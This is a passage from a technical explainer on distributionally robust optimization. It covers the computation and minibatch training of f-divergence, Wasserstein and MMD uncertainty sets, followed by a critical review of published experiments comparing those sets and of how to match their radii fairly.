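For an f-divergence set, the adversary's best response to a given model is easy to compute. With CVaR, the learner sorts the losses and averages the top fraction $\alpha$. For a χ² ball of radius $\rho$, the weights are proportional to the excess of each loss over a threshold, and sorting finds the threshold:

1. Compute the $n$ losses and sort them from highest to lowest.
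2. For each $k$, use running sums to find the mean $m_k$ and variance $s_k^2$ of the $k$ highest losses.
3. Compute the candidate threshold
$$\eta_k=m_k-\frac{s_k}{\sqrt{(1+\rho)k/n-1}},$$
skipping any $k$ for which the expression under the root is not positive.
4. Keep the $k$ for which $\eta_k$ lies between the $k$-th loss and the next one down, and give each loss above $\eta_k$ a weight proportional to its excess.

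If the radius is large enough to put all the weight on the highest loss, the learner can skip the search. For losses of 5, 2, 1 and 0 and a radius of 1, the threshold with all four losses is 0.13, which is above the lowest loss, so $k=4$ fails. With $k=3$, the threshold is 0.26 and the weights are 0.66, 0.24, 0.10 and 0. The worst-case risk is 3.87, compared with an average loss of 2.

KL needs no sorting. The weights are proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\lambda}$, and a one-dimensional search finds the $\lambda$ that matches the radius.

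Once the weights are known, the gradient of the worst-case risk is the weighted average of the examples' gradients. Carmon and Hausler (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Ball Oracle Acceleration*, give the time for one evaluation over $n$ examples as order $nd+n\log n$ when each loss takes time $d$. For a network, the $n\log n$ for sorting is negligible. Most of the time is spent computing the losses, and a single step with a million examples requires a million of them.

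### Training on batches

The usual training loop applies the same calculation to a batch:

1. Draw $m$ examples at random.
2. Compute their losses.
3. Find the worst-case weights within the batch.
4. Take a gradient step on the weighted loss.

Minimizing the worst-case risk of a random batch at each step takes almost the same compute as empirical risk minimization (ERM), but the batch risk is a biased estimate of the full-data risk. It is lower on average because the dual minimizes over its threshold separately in each batch.

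For example, suppose 5% of the examples have loss 1 and the rest have loss 0, so CVaR at 5% is 1. In a batch of 20, the estimate is the highest loss, which is 1 only if the batch contains an example with loss 1. The estimate averages 0.64 for batches of 20, 0.88 for batches of 200 and 0.96 for batches of 2,000, so the bias shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the batch size. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy et al., 2020) bounds the bias for CVaR and χ², and proves that, for convex losses, the number of gradients needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the training set or the number of parameters.

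Treating the dual variables as extra parameters removes the bias in the batch gradient, because the objective becomes an ordinary average over examples. For CVaR, the learner minimizes over $\theta$ and the threshold together. For a general f-divergence ball, it minimizes over $\theta$, $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda$. If a penalty proportional to the divergence replaces the hard limit, $\lambda$ is fixed and $\lambda_0$ is the only dual variable left to optimize.

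That gradient can be very noisy. At $\alpha=5\%$, examples below the threshold contribute nothing to the model's gradient, and the contribution of each of the others is multiplied by 20. With KL, an example whose loss is $10\lambda$ above $\lambda_0$ has its contribution multiplied by about $e^{9}$, or 8,000. According to Carmon and Hausler, stochastic gradients on the dual fail for general f-divergences because these factors are large and unstable.

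Levy and colleagues also analyse multilevel Monte Carlo, another way to reduce the bias. The learner usually draws a small batch, but occasionally draws a much larger one to estimate the bias of the small ones. The next table applies the rates listed by Carmon and Hausler to a million examples and a target worst-case risk within 0.01 of the lowest possible. It assumes convex losses with slope at most 1 and a parameter space of diameter about 1. The figures omit constants and logarithmic factors, so only large differences are meaningful.

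| Method | Evaluations, CVaR at 5% | Evaluations, χ² radius 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Full-data gradients | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| Multilevel Monte Carlo | 200,000 | 10 million |
| Carmon and Hausler | 20 million | 20 million |

The multilevel method loses its advantage as the uncertainty set grows to include distributions concentrated on a few examples. Carmon and Hausler's rate does not depend on the size or type of the divergence ball. They get it by repeatedly solving the problem in a small region of parameter space, where the worst-case weights cannot change much. For Group DRO with ten groups, a method that updates the group weights and the model together needs about 100,000 evaluations, because there are only ten group weights to learn.

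### Wasserstein sets and adversarial training

In the Wasserstein dual, the adversary moves each training example to the point where the loss minus $\lambda$ times the transport cost is highest. A few steps of gradient ascent on the input approximate this point, and the learner trains on the moved examples. This is adversarial training with a penalty on distance instead of a fixed limit. An ∞-Wasserstein ball gives the usual version, in which each example may move by at most $\varepsilon$. With five ascent steps, each training step takes about six times as much computation as under ERM. For non-convex losses, Dvurechensky and Zhu note that Wasserstein DRO relies on a relaxation that fixes $\lambda$ instead of the radius. If the transport cost is the squared distance and the gradient of the loss changes at a limited rate, a large enough $\lambda$ makes the adversary's objective concave, so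 gradient ascent finds the true maximum. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems* (2026) restricts which perturbations the adversary may apply to each input; lifting the restriction recovers the full Wasserstein ball. For piecewise quadratic losses, *Oracle-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization under Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets* (2026) replaces general-purpose solvers with an algorithm that divides the transport budget directly.

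### The three families compared

| | f-divergence | Wasserstein | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner problem | One weight per example | A new position for each example | An RKHS function above the loss on the whole domain |
| Cost per step | $m$ loss gradients, plus sorting | $m$ gradients for each ascent step, plus $m$ for training | One loss gradient per check point, plus features; $(n+M)^2$ kernel values in the convex program |
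| Assumptions on the loss | Finite on the training data | Limited growth; smoothness for a reliable inner search | An upper bound on a compact domain and no upward jumps in the limit |
| Settings to tune | Divergence, radius, batch size | Distance between points, radius or $\lambda$, ascent steps | Kernel, bandwidth, radius, domain, check points, number of features, tolerance |
| Large networks | Practical at nearly the cost of ERM | Practical at several times the cost of ERM | Hard, because check points cover high-dimensional domains poorly |

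## What have experiments comparing the sets found?

Chen and colleagues (2026), who reported the KL and MMD running times in the previous section, also compared accuracy. They trained the same network with Wasserstein, KL and MMD versions of one method, on data where each example is itself a collection. The MMD version had the lowest accuracy, but the gaps are small, and all three versions differ from the uncertainty sets described so far. Older experiments mostly compare an MMD method with ERM, so they provide little evidence about which distance is better.

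### Three distances on corrupted collections

The comparison used 1.2 million collections from the social network LiveJournal, with about ten members each. Given one collection as a query, the model had to find the collections most similar to it. The score, recall at 10, is the percentage of correct matches that appear among the first ten results.

The training collections were clean. In the test data, half of the queries were clean, 30% had about a tenth of their members corrupted, and 20% had about 40% corrupted. Corruption meant deleting members, replacing them or adding wrong ones.

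The network turns each collection into a vector. For each training collection, the adversary takes up to four nearby collections from the same batch and mixes their vectors. It uses two steps of gradient ascent to find mixing weights that raise the loss. The learner minimizes the ordinary loss plus half the loss on the mixture. The main method measures nearness with the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects the points onto many lines and averages the squared transport distances along them. The other versions use a different distance.

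| Method | Clean | 10% corrupted | 40% corrupted | Overall | Minutes per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.45 | 72.22 | 70.96 | 72.58 | – |
| MMD | 74.86 | 73.60 | 73.07 | 74.09 | 18.7 |
| KL | 74.92 | 74.14 | 73.87 | 74.45 | 14.2 |
| Wasserstein | 75.32 | 74.21 | 73.10 | 74.72 | 17.5 |
| Sliced Wasserstein | 75.64 | 74.63 | 73.25 | 74.86 | 15.6 |

Adding an adversary raised the overall score by 1.5 to 2.3 points, while the choice of distance changed it by at most 0.8. Chen and colleagues conclude that the sliced version performs best, but KL scored highest on the most corrupted queries. MMD scored lowest on all three subsets, although it was only 0.03 points behind Wasserstein on the most corrupted one.

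The overall score of 74.7 reported for Wasserstein looks wrong. Weighting the scores on the three subsets by their shares of the test data gives 74.5, though the same calculation reproduces the other four overall scores to within 0.04 points. A score of 74.5 would leave Wasserstein and KL practically level.

The scores are averages over five runs, reported without standard deviations. In the same paper's test on three-dimensional shapes, the main method's overall accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, about as large as the gap between the best and worst distances' scores here. Scores on the much larger LiveJournal data may vary less, but without knowing how much, it is hard to say whether MMD's last place is due to chance.

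It is also unclear whether the distances were tuned equally. Chen and colleagues list a radius of 0.1 and a limit of four neighbours for this task, without separate values for each distance. The adversary uses the four nearest neighbours or all those within the radius, whichever is fewer. If at least four neighbours lie within the radius, the distance affects only which collections the adversary mixes. Otherwise, the same radius may admit several neighbours under one distance and none under another.

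The comparison also differs from a contest between MMD, KL and Wasserstein balls around the training data in three ways:

- The adversary corrupts each collection separately, as in adversarial training. It cannot give some training examples more weight than others, which is all that a KL adversary does in ordinary DRO.
- KL is infinite between two collections unless every member of the first also belongs to the second. With ten members drawn from nearly two million, that almost never happens, so the KL version must use some smoothed estimate, which the paper does not describe.
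- The network itself compares collections by sliced Wasserstein distance, which gives that distance an advantage. Chen and colleagues offer this match as the reason for its lead.

Other design choices affected the results at least as much as the choice of distance. Replacing the network's sliced Wasserstein encoder with a plain average of the members lowered the overall score by 5.3 points. Letting the adversary pick the single worst neighbour instead of a mixture gave a score of 74.45, the same as switching to KL.

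### A problem with no cost for caution

The most striking result in favour of an MMD set comes from a 2021 simulation by Zeng and Lam. The loss was

$$\ell(\theta,z)=\tfrac12\|\theta-v\|^2+z^\top(\theta-v),$$

where $v$ is a fixed vector that the learner knows, and each of the five coordinates of $z$ is uniform between $-B$ and $B$. Over 500 trials with 200 examples and $B=100$, the average excess risk was on the order of 10 for ERM and below $10^{-20}$ for MMD DRO. The second figure is zero apart from rounding.

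ERM does badly because it fits the noise. Its solution is $v$ minus the sample mean of $z$, so its excess risk is half the squared length of that mean, which averages $5B^2/(6n)$. The best model is $\theta=v$, whose loss is zero for every $z$, so its worst-case risk is zero at any radius.

Zeng and Lam present the result as a check on their excess-risk bound, which is zero when some model has zero loss everywhere. With 50 examples and $B=1$, the excess risk fell sharply as the radius grew, and stayed near $10^{-19}$ for radii from 0.5 to 1. Their formula for 95% coverage gives a radius of 0.49.

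But almost any uncertainty set would have worked as well. If the set contains a distribution under which $z$ has mean zero, the worst-case risk at $\theta$ is at least $\tfrac12\|\theta-v\|^2$, so $v$ is the only minimizer. With 200 examples, a χ² ball of radius 0.06 contains such a distribution in about 95% of samples. A 1-Wasserstein ball contains one if its radius is at least the norm of the sample mean of $z$, which is typically about 9 when $B=100$. Plain robust optimization, which minimizes the worst-case loss over all possible $z$, also returns $v$.

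The experiment therefore shows an advantage of DRO over ERM but gives no evidence that MMD is the better distance. Zeng and Lam adapted the problem from Duchi and Namkoong's work on χ² balls. They chose the best of 13 MMD radii in each setting, while ERM had nothing to tune. This hardly affects the result, because every sufficiently large radius works. In most applications, too large a radius makes the model worse, and a fair test has to account for that.

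### Between ordinary and worst-case training

Zhu and colleagues ran two experiments in 2020 in which caution did have a drawback. They wanted to show that the method could be applied, and they say they were not trying to prove it superior.

The first was a least-squares problem with loss $\|(A_0+\xi A_1)\theta-b\|^2$, where $A_0$ and $A_1$ are known 10-by-10 matrices and $\xi$ is an uncertain number. The training data were ten values of $\xi$ between −0.5 and 0.5. The test range widened in steps, up to five times the original width. Over ten trials with 500 test values each, ERM's loss rose quickly as the range grew. Robust optimization was the least sensitive to the change but too conservative when the change was small. MMD DRO fell between ERM and robust optimization.

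The method's worst-case bound held for roughly as long as the test distribution stayed inside the ball. The MMD between the training and test data passed the ball's radius of 0.5 when the test range was about 2.5 times its original width, and the test loss rose above the bound at about the same point.

This problem could not clearly distinguish the distances even if the experiment had included other sets. The loss is quadratic in $\xi$, so a distribution affects the expected loss only through the means of $\xi$ and $\xi^2$. Two balls that allow the same pairs of values for these means give the same worst-case risk, even if they contain different distributions.

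Zhu and colleagues also tested the shortcut of checking the dual constraint only at the training examples, which limits the adversary to reweighting them. The resulting model was still moderately more robust than ERM. A χ² ball limits the adversary in the same way, so it might also have improved robustness, but they did not test one.

The second experiment compared MMD DRO with ERM and adversarial training, using a small neural network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. At test time, an attack changed every pixel by up to a chosen limit. Each method's error rate came from five trained networks and 500 test images. ERM did well on clean images and badly on strongly perturbed ones. Adversarial training had the lowest error under large perturbations but the highest on clean images. MMD DRO was more robust than ERM and lost little accuracy on clean images.

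Adversarial training is DRO with an ∞-Wasserstein ball, so this is in effect a comparison of MMD with a Wasserstein set. The shift moved every image by a limited amount, which is exactly what an ∞-Wasserstein ball describes, so it is unsurprising that the Wasserstein method did better at large perturbations. Its weakness on clean images may be due as much to the size of its ball as to the choice of distance. A smaller limit during training would usually reduce robustness somewhat but improve accuracy on clean images, and might have produced results much like those of MMD DRO.

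### Tests of a regularizer and of constraints

Staib and Jegelka's 2019 regression experiment, described in the section on penalties, compared two regularizers instead of two uncertainty sets. The target function was the difference of two Gaussian bumps, and the population was a fixed list of 10,000 points, so they could compute the true risk exactly. They repeated the easier version 100 times and the noisier version 1,000 times. They accounted for random variation more carefully than the other experiments did, but both regularizers came from the same kernel.

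Nemmour and colleagues (2022) studied problems where uncertainty affects a constraint. For example, an investor may want to keep the probability of a large loss below 5%, or a vehicle may have to avoid obstacles with 95% probability. The solution must satisfy the constraint under every distribution in an MMD ball. Because this exact condition is intractable, they replace it with a stricter one based on CVaR, and they check the dual constraint only at the training examples. Checking only those points failed in the earlier one-point example, but they prove that for their problem the error shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ in any dimension.

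They applied the method to a portfolio problem and to a control problem with non-convex constraints. The control problem illustrates the main practical argument for MMD here, that it can handle more types of constraints. According to Nemmour and colleagues, most Wasserstein methods for such problems require constraints that are linear in the uncertain quantity, with a few exceptions for quadratic, concave or convex ones. The MMD formulation is the same for all these types. This does not settle which distance does better on problems where both apply.

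### Bayesian optimization

Researchers have also used all three distances in distributionally robust Bayesian optimization, the search for a good design using a few expensive trials. Kirschner and colleagues introduced an MMD version in 2020. Husain, Nguyen and van den Hengel introduced an f-divergence version in 2023 and compared it with the MMD method on regret and amount of computation. Micheli and colleagues added a Wasserstein version in 2025.

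The MMD method takes more computation because its adversary's problem is larger. With $m$ possible contexts, it solves a convex program over $m$ weights for each candidate design, using an $m\times m$ kernel matrix that has a million entries when $m = 1{,}000$. An f-divergence method optimizes over two dual variables or, for χ², sorts the rewards once.

Regret is harder to compare. In robust problems, it usually means the worst-case reward of the best design minus that of the design the method chose, so it depends on the uncertainty set. The four-point example from the section on reweighting can be treated as a choice between only two designs, with losses (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 0, 1) across the contexts and each loss counted as a negative reward. Both designs have the same worst-case risk under the χ² set, so choosing the second causes no regret. Under the MMD set, the same choice causes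 a regret of 0.149. A method can therefore look good because the regret is calculated with its own set. Testing both methods on the same shifted distributions, chosen without reference to either set, avoids this problem.

### How to match radii fairly

Comparing distances also requires radii of comparable strength, because the same radius can allow different amounts of shift under different distances. At a radius of 0.5, the 5% group from the earlier examples can grow to 20% of the data under χ² and to 38% under KL. Under MMD it can grow to 40% if the two groups are completely dissimilar, and to 100% if their similarity is 0.9. The shift allowed by a Wasserstein radius of 0.5 depends on the units of the data.

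One could instead give every ball the same probability of containing the population. Zeng and Lam provide formulas for this, but the formulas are not equally tight. For χ² with $m$ possible outcomes, the radius is

$$\frac1n\left(m+2\log\frac4\delta+2\sqrt{m\log\frac4\delta}\right).$$

With 10 outcomes, 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, this formula gives a radius of 0.032, although about 0.017 is enough. The general MMD formula also gives a larger radius than necessary, as the bootstrap example showed. Simulation could correct for differences in how much the formulas overshoot, but the rule excludes χ² sets when the population is continuous.

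For shift at deployment, it makes more sense to choose a target shift and use the smallest ball of each kind that contains it, as with the children's share of the audience in the section on guarantees. The remaining differences come from the other distributions each ball contains. This rule also fails for some shifts. For example, if every data point moves slightly, no KL or χ² ball around the data contains the shifted distribution.

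A third rule is to choose the radii so that both adversaries can raise the ERM model's average loss by the same amount. In the four-point example, suppose ERM selects the model with losses (0, 0, 1, 1). The χ² adversary adds 0.100 to its average loss and the MMD adversary adds 0.115, so reducing the MMD radius from 0.1 to 0.087 makes them equal. At that radius, the MMD adversary adds 0.230 to the average loss of a model with losses (0, 1, 0, 1), compared with 0.100 for χ². Because the two adversaries are equally strong on the ERM model, this difference reflects which models each set penalizes.

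The most informative approach is to train each method at many radii and plot its loss on shifted data against its loss on unshifted data. The plot shows which method is more robust at the same loss on unshifted data, which can't be determined from a single setting per method. In the LiveJournal results, for example, KL scores 0.7 points less than the sliced method on clean queries and 0.6 points more on the most corrupted ones, but a different radius for either method might remove or reverse the difference. The newsvendor tests under contamination, described in the section on outliers, used a range of radii.

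A user has to choose one radius, so a practical test should also include that choice. Each method should get the same number of training runs for tuning and the same validation data, with a separate shifted dataset for the final score. Equal numbers of runs matter because MMD has a bandwidth to tune as well as a radius. Trying five radii takes five runs for χ², but trying each of them with five bandwidths takes 25 runs for MMD.

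The experiments on training a model fall well short of this standard.

| Experiment | Data | Compared with | Choice of radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 1.2 million collections | ERM, KL, two Wasserstein versions | 0.1 listed for the task, none for each distance |
| Zeng and Lam | Simulated, five dimensions | ERM | Best of 13 values |
| Zhu and colleagues, least squares | 10 examples | ERM, robust optimization | Fixed at 0.5 |
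| Zhu and colleagues, digits | Images of zeros and ones | ERM, adversarial training | Fixed at 0.5 |
| Staib and Jegelka | 100 or 1,000 simulated examples | Ordinary kernel regularizer | A range of penalty weights |

The experiments that use balls around the training data are small, and the only large experiment does not use them. There appear to be no published results for an MMD set on the larger group-shift benchmarks.

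None of the experiments in the table includes the most obvious baseline, χ², which is the closest relative of the MMD set that only reweights the data. Comparing the two would take fairly little computation, since both can use the same network and batches, and the MMD version needs only an additional kernel matrix for each batch. Running both on Waterbirds, with a kernel on the network's last hidden layer, would test whether the kernel's similarity information helps the smallest group or, as the four-point example suggests, shifts weight away from it.
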